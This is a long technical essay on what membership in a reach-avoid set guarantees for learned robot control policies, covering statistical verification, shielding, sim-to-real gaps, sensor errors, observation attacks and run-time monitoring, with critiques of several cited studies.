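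Suppose that 299 such rollouts all succeed. If 1% or more of starts failed, the chance of seeing no failure would be at most 0.99^299, or about 4.95%, so the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With one failure, the same conclusion would require 473 rollouts. The required number doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, and the engineer needs neither equations nor Lipschitz constants. But the number grows quickly as the bound tightens, and showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million rollouts without a failure. If the 50 successful drone flights had been independent random draws from the certified set, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below 5.8%.

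The starts must be independent. Taking 299 states from a single trajectory would be little better than one test, because they all lead to the same outcome. Testing several policies also weakens the result. If an engineer tests 20 policies that each fail from 1% of starts, the chance that at least one passes all 299 rollouts is about 64%.

The same statistics can correct a learned set. Li and colleagues contrast their own deterministic guarantees with the probabilistic guarantees for learned sets in two papers by Lin and Bansal, from 2023 and 2024. The 2024 paper is *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. Both techniques in its title can use the results of random tests to set a safe threshold for a network's output.

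Scenario optimisation chooses the least restrictive setting that is consistent with all the random samples, then bounds how often a new sample will violate it. To correct a learned reach-avoid set, an engineer can draw 299 random states, simulate the policy from each, and find the lowest network output among the states that failed. If this is −0.12, the corrected set contains only the states with an output below −0.12. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of all states are false successes, meaning that their output is below the threshold but the policy fails from them. The engineer chose the threshold after seeing the results, but because it is only one number, the 95% confidence still follows from 0.99^299 ≈ 0.05.

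This 1% is a share of all states, including those the corrected set rejects. If the set accepts only a tenth of all states, up to 10% of the accepted ones could fail. To bound the failure rate among accepted states, the engineer has to fix the threshold and then test new random states from the accepted set. The correction can also empty the set, since one failed state with a very low output can push the threshold below almost every other output.

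Conformal prediction gives a similar result by ranking states. The engineer gives each failed state its network output as a score and each successful state a score of +∞. Since a new random state comes from the same distribution as the 299 tested states, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 300, apart from ties. The chance that it has the lowest score, and is therefore a false success, is at most 1 in 300. This figure is an average over possible test samples, and an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a higher chance of false successes. The scenario bound of 1% is higher because it holds for the actual threshold with 95% confidence.

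None of these bounds gives the probability that the policy will succeed from a particular state. Without randomness, the policy either always succeeds from a given state or always fails. Suppose the vehicle's starts are spread evenly between 0 and 6, and a training error makes the policy fail from every start between 2.00 and 2.03. The policy fails from only 0.5% of starts, so it has a 22% chance of passing all 299 rollouts, and the conclusion that its failure rate is below 1% would be correct. But if the charging station is at 2.01, the vehicle will fail every time it starts from there. The bound applies only to starts drawn the same way as the test starts, so an operator who cares about the charging station has to run a rollout from 2.01.

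## What membership implies while the model is correct

Even a perfect proof of membership leaves open what the operator gains from it. Suppose that the model of the dynamics is exact, that the operator knows the current state s exactly, and that s really belongs to the policy's set for T steps. If the policy π then chooses every action, the following is certain:

- Under reading (a), the system is in the target at step T and outside the failure set at every step from 0 through T.
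- Under reading (b), the system is in the target at some step k no later than T and outside the failure set at every step from 0 through k.
- Under reading (c), the system is in the target at some step k no later than T and outside the failure set at every step from 0 through T.

The same guarantees hold for the robust set under every disturbance within the assumed limits, and for the probabilistic set with probability at least p.

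If the vehicle on a line is in the set for m steps and has not yet arrived, its next state under π is in the set for m − 1 steps, because it lies on the same successful run. The same reasoning applies to each later state until the vehicle arrives.

### After arrival

Under reading (b), membership guarantees nothing about the steps after arrival. Gong, Li and Herbert (2025), in *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets*, count this among the major drawbacks of standard reachability analysis.

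Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, simulated an air taxi that had to fly to a drop-off point without hitting a building or two other aircraft. In 1,000 runs from random starts, a policy trained only to reach the target safely did so 98.9% of the time but never stayed there. In the runs they inspected, the taxi arrived too fast to stop, flew out of the target and looped back.

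In a reach-avoid-stay problem, the system also has to remain in the target. As in *Winning a Won Game*, the usual solution starts with the states in the target from which a controller can keep the system there forever. Suppose that the vehicle has momentum, so at each step it can lower its speed by at most 1 before moving forward by its new speed. If it arrives at 5 with speed 2, it can brake to speed 1, move to 6 and stop there. If it arrives at 5 with speed 3, the hardest braking takes it to 7 and then to 8, outside the target. These states therefore include position 5 with speed 2 but not with speed 3.

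This smaller set then becomes the target. One policy brings the system there, and another keeps it inside. Chenevert and colleagues prove that, if training introduces no errors, the resulting set is the largest possible for the task, even against the worst disturbances. For a cart on a track, they computed the set with a table instead of a network, and it was more than eight times as large as the set from an older method. Their two-stage policy for the air taxi reached the target safely in 94.3% of runs and also stayed there in 93.0%.

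The advantage was much smaller for a drone that had to follow a ground vehicle. The two-stage policy reached the target and stayed there in 94.1% of runs, compared with 91.4% for the policy trained only to arrive. Chenevert and colleagues think the moving target explains the smaller advantage. A drone that approached too fast would overshoot when the vehicle turned, so even the policy trained only to arrive had to learn to approach slowly. Whether a reach-avoid policy stays in its target may therefore depend on details of the task unrelated to staying.

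For a fixed policy, the corresponding set contains the target states from which the policy never leaves the target. This set is empty for the drive policy and is the whole target for a policy that stops at 5 or beyond. To prove that a policy stays in a set forever once inside, it is enough to show that one step from any state in the set ends in the set.

Gong and colleagues require the system to visit several targets by their deadlines and then settle at a chosen point, or as close to it as disturbances allow. Their program simulates a run from each point of a grid, and at each step it picks a random action from those that keep each requirement achievable on its own. It accepts a starting point if the run meets all the deadlines and then enters a region where a function computed beforehand guarantees that the system can settle safely. For a car with three state variables and two targets,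 the program took about 190 seconds to test some 257,000 starting points. It rejects some starting points that could succeed, because the random actions can waste time or lead to a state where no action meets all the requirements at once.

Ordinary reach-avoid-stay allows the system to enter the target and leave it before settling there. *Winning a Won Game* forbids this, because a racing car that overtakes and then falls behind has not completed its task. During the approach, the method therefore treats a target state as a failure if no controller can keep the system in the target from that state. The vehicle with momentum would have to slow down before it reached 5, since arriving with speed 3 would count as a failure.

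The paper uses the resulting values in a safety filter, a program that changes another controller's actions when necessary. In simulation, a four-legged robot had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap and land safely while a trained opponent pushed it with up to 30 newtons. The underlying controller only walked towards the far side. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs with each filter.

| Filter designed for | No failure | Crossed the gap | Crossed and remained safe |
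|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reaching and avoiding | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reaching, avoiding and staying | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The robot crossed the gap and then failed in about 24% of runs with the reach-avoid filter and about 3% with the third filter. Not all of these runs formally failed after reaching the target, which also required the robot to be upright and close to the ground. A robot that landed badly may never have met those conditions. Results were similar in simulated car races, where 56.8% of races had no collision with the reach-avoid filter, compared with 98.0% with the third filter. The car also made more lasting overtakes with the third filter (9.6 per race against 3.6).

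### After the deadline and between steps

Readings (a) and (c) rule out failure after arrival, but only until step T. Starting from 0, the drive policy brings the vehicle to 6 at step 3, and the vehicle fails two steps later. The operator can extend the guarantee by showing that the state at step T belongs to the set for a new horizon. Under reading (b), this check may not rule out later failure. Position 6 belongs to the set for every horizon because it is already in the target, but the vehicle still drives on past 9.

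The guarantee also covers only the states at whole time steps. Suppose a thin obstacle lies between 2.9 and 3.1. Starting from 0, the drive policy produces the positions 2, 4 and 6, all outside the obstacle. Position 0 therefore belongs to the reach-avoid set under all three readings, although a real vehicle would hit the obstacle on its way from 2 to 4.

A larger safety margin solves this problem if the distance travelled per step has a known limit D. Every point on the path is within D/2 of a position where the program checks for failure, so if the system is at least D/2 away from the failure set at every check, it cannot fail in between. The vehicle travels 2 units per step, so it must be at least 1 unit from the obstacle at each check. At positions 2 and 4 it is only 0.9 units away, so the stricter test correctly rejects the run. Shorter steps also help, because the vehicle could not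 jump over the obstacle with steps of less than 0.2 units.

How much this matters depends on the robot's speed and the shape of the obstacles. A robot that runs at 3.1 metres per second and checks for collisions 50 times per second moves 6.2 centimetres between checks. The obstacles that He and colleagues used in training were cylinders with a radius of 40 centimetres. A point moving in a straight line at that speed could cut at most about 1.2 millimetres into such a cylinder without being detected, but it could pass right through a cable or a thin pole.

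Gong and colleagues model the time between checks more closely. Their controller holds each action constant for a short interval while the system moves continuously, and their definition forbids failure at every moment. But their proof for finite deadlines uses the value only at the ends of the intervals. The system may touch the obstacle during an interval even if it can avoid it from both ends, so the proof appears to need a margin of the same kind.

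### When another controller acts

Membership assumes that π chooses every action. An operator may want to use a different controller most of the time, for example one that drives more smoothly, and keep π as a backup. Shielding makes this possible. Before each step, a program computes the state that the other controller's proposed action would lead to. If that state is in π's reach-avoid set, the program allows the action. Otherwise π acts.

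Under reading (b), let S_m be the set of states from which π succeeds with m steps left. For the drive policy, S_3 is [−1, 7], S_2 is [1, 7], S_1 is [3, 7] and S_0 is [5, 7]. If the vehicle starts in S_3 and the program always compares the next state with S_3, the vehicle cannot fail before it arrives, because S_3 contains no failure states and the vehicle stays in S_3 until arrival. The program allows another controller's action only if the next state is in S_3. If π acts instead, it succeeds from the next state with two steps left, so that state is in S_2, which lies inside S_3. The same reasoning applies to each later step until arrival.

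This proof works only if the policy's actions do not depend on the time left, because otherwise S_2 might not lie inside S_3. It also fails under reading (a), where the drive policy itself leaves the three-step set on a successful run. With disturbances, the program must use the robust set and allow an action only if every possible next state is in that set.

The vehicle is now safe until it reaches the target, but it may never get there. Suppose the other controller always proposes to stand still. At position 0, the next state is then 0, which is in S_3, so the program allows the action at every step. At each check, π could bring the vehicle to the target within 3 steps, but the 3-step limit restarts at the next check.

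The filter in *Winning a Won Game* also has no deadline, so it does not guarantee that the system ever reaches the target. If the values are exact, the paper's main theorem guarantees that the task remains achievable from almost every start where it was achievable, whatever the underlying controller does, and that the system stays in the target if it gets there. A controller that kept the system still at a safe distance forever would satisfy the theorem. The robot in the experiments crossed the gap because its underlying controller kept walking it towards the gap.

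The program can guarantee arrival by counting down the remaining time. With m steps left, it allows an action only if the next state is in S_{m−1}, and otherwise π acts. If the vehicle starts in S_T, it is in S_{T−t} after t steps unless it has already arrived. An allowed action preserves this by the rule, and π preserves it because it continues a successful run. The vehicle therefore arrives within T steps, since S_0 contains only target states.

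If the vehicle stood still at 0 with 3 steps left, it would be at 0 with 2 steps left. Since 0 is not in S_2 = [1, 7], the program rejects standing still and π moves the vehicle to 2. The program also rejects standing still at 2 and at 4, so the vehicle reaches 6 on the last step. From 2 with 3 steps left, the vehicle may stand still once, but π must then move it to 4 and 6.

The countdown also works under reading (a), and for policies that use the time left, because each step has its own set. Under reading (c), the program must also record whether the vehicle has reached the target, because after that the vehicle only needs to avoid failure until the deadline.

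Because the program intervenes only when no spare time is left, the other controller can delay arrival until the deadline. Gong and colleagues observe this in their own method, which allows any action while the system has spare time. There, every run that starts outside the target reaches the target's edge exactly at the deadline. This does no harm if the model is exact, but it leaves no time to absorb a small delay.

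*Steering with Contingencies* (Lishkova, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of clock in one filter. In its example, an aircraft must land on one of six runways and be able to divert to others if conditions change. The time left to reach the chosen runway counts down, while the alternatives only have to remain reachable within a fixed time, such as 5 seconds, at every moment. The gap is useful here because the aircraft should be able to reach the alternatives without flying to them. The aircraft had to change its path to keep two runways reachable within 5 seconds, and its path was more direct when it had to keep only one reachable within 3.5 seconds.

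Lishkova and colleagues prove that the aircraft reaches the chosen runway by its deadline without hitting an obstacle if an allowed action always exists and the value function is smooth. They acknowledge that real value functions are rarely smooth. The proof also assumes that the chosen runway stays the same. If the pilot diverts, the countdown starts again with the time allowed for the alternatives. A pilot who kept switching runways before reaching one could therefore stay in the air indefinitely, even with every runway still reachable in time.

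Two controllers can take turns without failing if both keep the system in the same safe set, but one may undo the other's progress towards the target. A countdown prevents this by requiring each step to lead to a state from which π can reach the target within the time left.

### A recovery policy outside the set

He and colleagues reverse the roles used in shielding, where membership guarantees that the backup policy will succeed. Their reach-avoid set belongs to the running policy, which is normally in control. The recovery policy is the backup, and it takes over at the threshold of −0.05, when the network classifies the state as outside the set or too close to its edge. Membership in the running policy's set implies nothing about what the recovery policy will do.

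If the value were exact and nothing disturbed the robot, the recovery policy would never act before arrival on a run that started with a value below −0.05. The value is low because the run later gets deep enough into the target without failing, and it cannot rise until the robot reaches that point. On a run that started outside the set, the recovery policy would take over at once, even if the collision were still several seconds away. Switching on the exact value could therefore never turn a success of the running policy into a failure, and any gains would come from starts outside the set, where membership guarantees nothing.

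During recovery, a program searches for combinations of forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate at which the network would predict success for the running policy. It chooses the combination that brings the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 seconds. The recovery policy then tries to reach those speeds as quickly as possible. It receives no information about obstacles, so it relies entirely on the chosen speeds to avoid them.

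The search assumes that the robot already moves at the chosen speeds, but a running robot needs time to slow down. If it takes half a second to slow evenly from 3 to 1 metres per second, it travels 1 metre in the meantime. It could then hit an obstacle 80 centimetres ahead even if the running policy would have avoided that obstacle at 1 metre per second. Guaranteeing the recovery would require a separate reach-avoid set, with the recovery policy as π and the running policy's set as the target.

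He et al. compared the robot with and without this supervision in simulation, using three training runs for each version and 10,000 random test episodes. They also varied the reward for speed. The speeds in the table are averages over successful runs only.

| Speed reward | Supervision | Success | Collision | Timeout | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | no | 73.3% | 26.1% | 0.6% | 2.55 |
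| Doubled | yes | 78.9% | 4.4% | 16.7% | 2.15 |
| Normal | no | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 |
| Normal | yes | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 |
| Halved | no | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 |
| Halved | yes | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 |

With the normal speed reward, supervision reduced collisions by 16 percentage points but increased timeouts by 14.2. The success rate rose by only 1.8 points, well within the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 4.2 and 4.4 points), so there is no good evidence that supervision made the robot more likely to arrive. Supervision may have turned some collisions into successes and some successes into timeouts, but the averages cannot show this without a comparison of the same episodes with and without supervision.

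He and colleagues conclude that supervision breaks the trade-off between agility and safety. They measure agility by the speed of successful runs and safety by the share of runs without a collision, so a timeout lowers neither score. At similar speeds, however, the supervised policy succeeded less often. With the normal speed reward, it ran at 2.08 metres per second and succeeded in 79.1% of runs, while the unsupervised policy with half that reward ran at 2.04 metres per second and succeeded in 83.2%. The supervised policy had far fewer collisions (5.7% against 15.5%) but far more timeouts (15.2% against 1.3%). That is a good trade for a robot that might injure someone, but reaching the goal is still part of the task.

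The paper attributes the timeouts to dense obstacles that form a dead end, where the robot would first have to move away from its goal. This is plausible, but the unsupervised policy faced equally dense obstacles and rarely timed out, probably because it crashed in many of the places where the supervised robot stopped or turned back. The switch may also have prolonged some of these episodes, because the running policy can head for the same gap again as soon as the recovery policy has slowed the robot down. The switching rule doesn't require any progress between recoveries.

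A countdown would not solve this problem in their design. As time ran out, more states would fall outside the running policy's set, and the slower recovery policy would take over more often. In shielding, the countdown returns control to a policy that is certain to arrive in the time left, but in their design no policy is known to arrive from the states where the recovery policy acts.

Supervision also reduced collisions for the more cautious policy that He and colleagues trained with constrained PPO, but its success rate fell from 77.4% to 70.5%. By subtraction, timeouts rose from 13.5% of runs to about 26.7%. The size of the drop in success is uncertain because this policy's success rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points without supervision.

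## What membership implies for the deployed system

An operator who knows that a state belongs to the policy's set has a guarantee about a model. To conclude that the real robot will arrive safely from that state, the operator needs five more premises:

1. The robot moves as the model predicts, or deviates only within the disturbances that the model allows.
2. The sensors report the state correctly.
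3. The surroundings stay as the model describes them.
4. The policy running on the robot is the one that the engineers analysed.
5. The target set and the failure set capture what people care about.

If one of these premises is false, the robot may still arrive, but membership is no longer a reason to expect that it will. If each premise fails in at most 1% of runs, at least 95% of runs satisfy all five, even if the failures are related.

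### Dynamics

Position 0 is in the drive policy's set because, in the model, the vehicle moves exactly 2 units per step. If the real wheels slip and the vehicle moves only 1.6 units per step, it passes through 1.6 and 3.2 and is at 4.8 when its time runs out.

In tests by He and colleagues, for example, a running policy reached a peak speed of 4.0 metres per second in simulation but only 3.1 on the real robot. The training goals were less than 8 metres away and the robot had at least 7 seconds to reach them, so the lower speed would rarely make it miss the deadline. But the difference shows that the same policy produces different trajectories in simulation and on the real robot, so a path that clears an obstacle in simulation may hit it in reality.

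To prepare the policy for such differences, they varied the simulator during training. They drew the friction factor from the range 0.4 to 1.1, changed the mass of the body by up to 1.5 kilograms, and added random torques to the motors. When they trained without the random torques, the real robot hit the ground with its head while running.

This repair improves the policy but doesn't produce a reach-avoid set for the real robot. Each combination of friction and mass gives a different closed loop with its own set, and an operator who doesn't know the friction can rely only on states that belong to all of these sets. He and colleagues also loaded the robot with 12 kilograms, eight times the largest mass change in training, and the policy still worked. That is good evidence that the policy is robust, but nobody computed which states belong to the loaded robot's set.

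A robust set covers slip, wind and payload, provided that their combined effect on each step stays within the assumed bound. It guarantees nothing if the effect exceeds that bound. Position 4.5 is in the drive policy's robust set for disturbances of up to 0.5, but a disturbance of 0.6 takes the vehicle from there to 7.1, past the target, and the policy never turns it back.

Engineers have to choose the bound on disturbances. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that adversarial training can learn the worst disturbance only within a prescribed range. Li and colleagues suggest estimating this range from earlier data or a physical model. The range in their drone race, for example, did not cover weak batteries.

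Assuming a larger bound on the disturbance removes states from the robust set. If the vehicle's disturbance can be as large as 1, the drive policy's robust set contains only position 4 and the target, and with any larger bound it contains only the target.

Another option is to update the model during operation. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, do this for robots such as drones, whose dynamics change with payload or wind. A neural network learns the current disturbance from recent data, and conformal prediction estimates how wrong the network may be. The controller is conservative while this uncertainty is high and becomes less so as data accumulate. The guarantee holds only with a certain probability, and it assumes that the model and the trajectory change smoothly, which may not be true when a drone suddenly drops its payload.

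### Measurement

The operator uses sensors to decide whether the current state is in the set, and the policy uses them to choose its actions, so a sensor error can do harm in either step. For example, if the vehicle is at 7.5 but the sensor reads 6.5, the operator accepts a state outside the set.

The drive policy doesn't use the vehicle's position, so a wrong position reading can't change its actions. A wrong reading can matter for a policy that adds 2 to the position when it is below 5 and 0 otherwise. Its reach-avoid set is [−1, 7]. With accurate readings, it takes the vehicle from 0.8 through 2.8 and 4.8 to 6.8. If the sensor reads 0.3 too high, the vehicle stops at 4.8, where the reading is 5.1, and never reaches the target.

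In simulation, He and colleagues could calculate the 11 distances to obstacles exactly. On the real robot, another neural network predicted these distances from a depth camera's images. They tested the robot in a dim, narrow corridor, in a hall with furniture, and on an open playground with few obstacles. It succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each site. Its only collision in the corridor happened because the prediction network failed to detect some objects in the poor light.

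The value network could not have prevented this collision, because it receives the same 11 distances as the running policy. If the camera misses an object, both networks receive distances that indicate an open corridor, and the value network may confidently predict success. In training, He and colleagues added noise that changed the policy's distances by at most about 22%. If the camera misses an object 1 metre away and measures the wall behind it, 5 metres away, the reported distance is five times the true one.

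The robot also uses its camera to estimate how far it has travelled and where the goal now is. He et al. consider the policy robust to drift in this estimate because it still works when they change the goal mid-run. But if the estimate has drifted by 60 centimetres, the robot will head for a point 60 centimetres from the real goal. It may then stop outside the target even though, by its own estimate, it has arrived.

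Ten runs per site can't establish a high success rate. If the runs were independent, 10 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 74%, and 9 successes would show only that it is above 61%. A robot that fails in one run out of five still has an 11% chance of succeeding 10 times in a row. Runs in the same corridor on the same day are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Unlike a proof about the model, though, the trials test the motors, camera, surroundings and software together.

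For a fixed policy, engineers can include measurement errors in the reachability calculation. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, combine the sensors, the program that estimates the state, and the controller into one closed loop:

h(x, d, e) = f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), d).

Here p gives the observation of state x, q estimates the state from that observation, e is the perception error, and d is the disturbance. The standard calculation assumes that the controller knows the true state and chooses the best action for it. Analysing one fixed policy instead of the best possible control has another advantage. There is no action left to choose, so the calculation can treat e as a second disturbance.

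If the sensor error can be as large as 0.3, the vehicle that stops at 5 or beyond may stop too early when it is between 4.7 and 5. Starts that lead there can fail in the same way, so under reading (b) the set [−1, 7] loses the intervals [0.7, 1), [2.7, 3) and [4.7, 5). Position 0.8 is in the first of these intervals.

If the policy is a neural network, finding the worst perception error exactly may be too hard. In that case, Lin and colleagues compute bounds on the policy's output and assume that any action within them is possible. This may reject safe states but doesn't accept unsafe ones. Their analysis covers safety but not reaching a target, and it requires error bounds large enough to contain every perception error that occurs in deployment. An undetected object in a dark corridor would require a very large bound.

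The neighbourhood certificates of Li and colleagues cover every state within a given distance of the measured initial state, so they tolerate initial measurement errors up to that distance. The certified actions are also fixed in advance, so later sensor errors can't change them.

### Surroundings

He et al. trained their value network with stationary obstacles. The real robot dodged a person, a stroller and a swinging leg, but they say the values can generalise only to almost static surroundings. They warn that the robot may collide with an object that moves faster than the robot can under its recovery policy.

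The recovery policy was trained on commands of up to 1.5 metres per second forwards or backwards and 0.3 metres per second sideways. A person walks at roughly 1.4 metres per second, so a jogger could easily catch the robot while it was recovering.

Moving obstacles are a problem because the network's inputs include the distances to obstacles at one moment but not the obstacles' speeds. A pillar 2 metres ahead and a person at the same distance walking towards the robot produce the same 11 numbers, so the network returns the same value for both. If the robot runs at 3 metres per second, it reaches the pillar in 0.67 seconds, but it meets a person approaching at 1.5 metres per second in 0.44 seconds.

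One fix is to add the other object's position and velocity to the state and treat its future movement as a disturbance, as Li et al. do with the second drone. The guarantee then holds for every movement within the assumed limits, but each object adds state variables. He et al. suggest predicting how obstacles will move, which requires fewer worst-case assumptions but makes the guarantee depend on the prediction.

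Static surroundings can also differ from the model. All the obstacles in the simulated training were cylinders, and the real robot sometimes trembled near a wall. To fix this, He and colleagues sometimes replaced the distances to anything well beyond the goal with shorter random ones during training. The policy learned to tolerate unfamiliar shapes, but again this doesn't show which states it succeeds from when it is near a wall.

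If a new obstacle appears in a verified area, engineers may not have to redo the whole proof. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a method for repairing barrier certificates, which are functions that are zero or negative at all permitted starts and positive in all failure states, with a further condition that prevents the system from crossing between them. The method keeps the old function in the part of the state space that the new obstacle doesn't affect and uses a new one elsewhere. The proof requires all permitted starts to lie in the unaffected part.

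The repaired certificate proves that the system avoids the new obstacle, but not that it reaches the target. A detour may take too long, so a starting state can remain safe but no longer belong to the reach-avoid set.

### Attacks on observations

An attacker who can alter the robot's observations changes the closed loop from f(s, π(h(s))) to f(s, π(h(s) + δ)), where δ is the change to the observation. The reach-avoid set computed for δ = 0 therefore describes a different system from the one under attack.

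Random noise in training doesn't protect against this. For the vehicle that starts at 0.8 and stops when its sensor reads 5 or more, suppose each reading has a random error spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3. The vehicle stops too early only if the error at 4.8 is at least 0.2, which happens one time in six. An attacker limited to the same range can choose an error of 0.3 and make the vehicle stop too early every time.

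The difference grows with the number of inputs, because random errors partly cancel, while an attacker can choose errors that all push the output the same way. If an output is the sum of n equally weighted inputs with independent, uniformly distributed errors, the worst total error is √(3n) times the typical random one. This factor is about 6 for the 11 distances and about 208 for the 14,400 pixels of the robot's depth image. Neural networks are not simple sums, but this calculation shows why a policy can pass many tests with noisy images and still be easy to attack.

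*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) demonstrates such an attack on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple controller steers towards the centreline. Earlier studies had proved that this system keeps the aircraft on the runway from most starting states under normal conditions. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.021 and made the aircraft leave the runway.

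The paper proposes a safety filter as a defence. At each step, the filter computes a box that contains every state consistent with the image and the assumed attack strength. If the controller's action could be unsafe from any state in the box, the filter replaces it with the action with the best worst-case outcome. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same start and in all 100,000 sampled variations of the run. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds per step, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

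The proof requires a known limit on the attack and on the estimator's ordinary errors. It also assumes that a single direction of control is safe for all the doubtful states in the box. If one state requires turning left and another requires turning right, no action is safe for both. Rober and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. They also tested it only for staying safe, so it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft reaches its goal.

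He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, study a wheeled robot that drives among obstacles. For each state on a recorded run, they compute guaranteed bounds on the actions the policy could take if every input were wrong by up to 0.01. They then simulate nine combinations of speed and turning rate from within these bounds, each for one control interval. A state passes if none of the nine leads to a collision.

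| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that passed, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| States that passed, runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The collision rate was almost five times as high in the 500 real trials as in simulation, but the proportion of states that passed hardly changed. He, Huang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the policy keeps its safety margins on the real robot. It is more convincing as evidence that the proportion of states that pass is a poor predictor of how often the robot will crash, since more than nine out of ten states passed even in runs that ended in a collision.

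This is unsurprising, since the test covers only one control interval, and a collision may become unavoidable many intervals before it happens. The paper calls the test "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". A proof of membership would have to follow all the possible actions through the dynamics at each step until the robot reached its target. The error limit of 0.01 also matches a noise setting used in training and isn't a measured limit of the robot's sensors.

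The bounds are rigorous, but computing them took 2.5 seconds per state, even though the researchers had kept the network small for this purpose. That is too slow for a robot to use the bounds to check its actions while driving.

### Changes to the policy

Retraining can change a policy's reach-avoid set, as it did when the drive policy's step grew from 2 to 2.1. Compressing the network to fit a smaller computer can also change the set. If compression rounds the stopping threshold from 5 to 4.9, a vehicle that starts at 0.95 passes through 2.95 and stops at 4.95, just short of the target.

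Even an unchanged network can compute different outputs on different hardware. Computers round the result of each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can differ between machines. In ordinary double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour. Every verification program they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

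Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive verifiers. Rounding probably changes the output of an ordinary trained network only slightly, so the result matters most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier. It also shows that a proof that assumes exact arithmetic, or one computer's arithmetic, may not hold for the arithmetic on the robot.

Membership also depends on the policy's timing. Suppose the vehicle with the stopping policy acts on its position from one step earlier. From 4, it moves to 6, then acts on its old position, 4, and moves on to 8. Under reading (a), the delay removes position 4 from the set for three steps.

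On He and colleagues' robot, the network that predicts distances takes 9 milliseconds to process an image. At top speed, the robot moves about 3 centimetres in that time. He and colleagues note that updates can be considerably slower when other programs share the computer. At ten updates per second, the robot would move 31 centimetres between updates at that speed.

The fix is to analyse the compressed network with the robot's arithmetic and delays, and to repeat the analysis after every change. A checksum can confirm that the robot is running the approved file, but it can't detect whether the robot's computer is slower than the one assumed in the analysis.

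### Missing harms

Manganaris and colleagues write that making a system behave "as desired" is "fraught with ambiguity". A reach-avoid problem removes the ambiguity by reducing the aim to two sets, but anything left out of those sets has no effect on the result. In the work of He and colleagues, only certain collisions count as failures. If the robot passes a child's face at 3 metres per second with 1 centimetre to spare, the run counts as a success, and a more accurate network or a stronger proof would not change that.

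The two policies also have different definitions of failure. The running policy is penalised when the robot's knees touch the ground, but the recovery policy may use the knees to brake. That seems sensible in an emergency, but a successful recovery can then include contact that would count as a failure for the running policy.

The target set can be incomplete in the same way. Training rewards the running policy for facing the right direction at the goal, but the target margin depends only on distance, so even a robot that arrives facing a wall is in the target set.

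Some tasks can't be described with a target set and a failure set. Manganaris and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit two offices repeatedly, stay out of a conference room while it is busy, and visit a break room at least once. A single reach-avoid problem can't express this task because it ends at the first arrival or at a deadline, but temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can. Even then, the specification can include only requirements that someone has thought of.

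Adding a harm to the failure set can only shrink the reach-avoid set. If the vehicle must not stand on a crossing between 3.9 and 4.1, the drive policy's set under reading (b) loses every start within 0.1 of 0, 2 or 4. If the policy is fixed, engineers can often make such a change without new simulations by relabelling the recorded runs and retraining only the value network, provided the recordings contain the relevant information. If a harm can't be written as a formula, they can learn the failure set from labelled examples.

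### Monitoring at run time

A robot can check some of the premises while it runs. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches a capable but unverified controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one when necessary. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), later versions added neural controllers and removed the need to verify the backup in advance by deciding at run time when to switch. The robot from He and colleagues has the same structure, but its backup is unproved.

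The monitor can check the dynamics by comparing each movement with the model. Under the drive policy with disturbances of up to 0.5, the vehicle should move between 1.5 and 2.5 units per step, and any other movement shows that the robust guarantee no longer applies. But the alarm comes only after the movement. A vehicle that a disturbance of 0.6 has pushed from 4.5 to 7.1 is already past the target, and only a backup that can reverse can bring it back. The backup's own reach-avoid set must therefore include the states in which alarms occur.

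Sensor errors make this check less sensitive. If each position reading can be wrong by 0.3, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.6. A permitted movement may then be measured as anything from 0.9 to 3.1. A monitor that never raises false alarms has to tolerate this range, so it will miss many disturbances that exceed the bound.

When the surroundings change, the monitor can repeat the membership test with the latest obstacle positions. The certificates of Li and colleagues are fast enough for ten checks per second. The certified neighbourhood or the safety margin has to allow for the distance the robot covers between checks.

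A monitor that uses the same camera as the policy will miss the same objects. A separate sensor, such as a laser scanner that doesn't depend on room light, would have had a better chance of preventing the collision in the corridor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* adds that existing guarantees for such monitors assume estimation error is either absent or random. If errors are random, engineers can estimate how often the monitor will fail. But an attacker who controls the monitor's inputs may make it impossible to tell whether the robot should switch.

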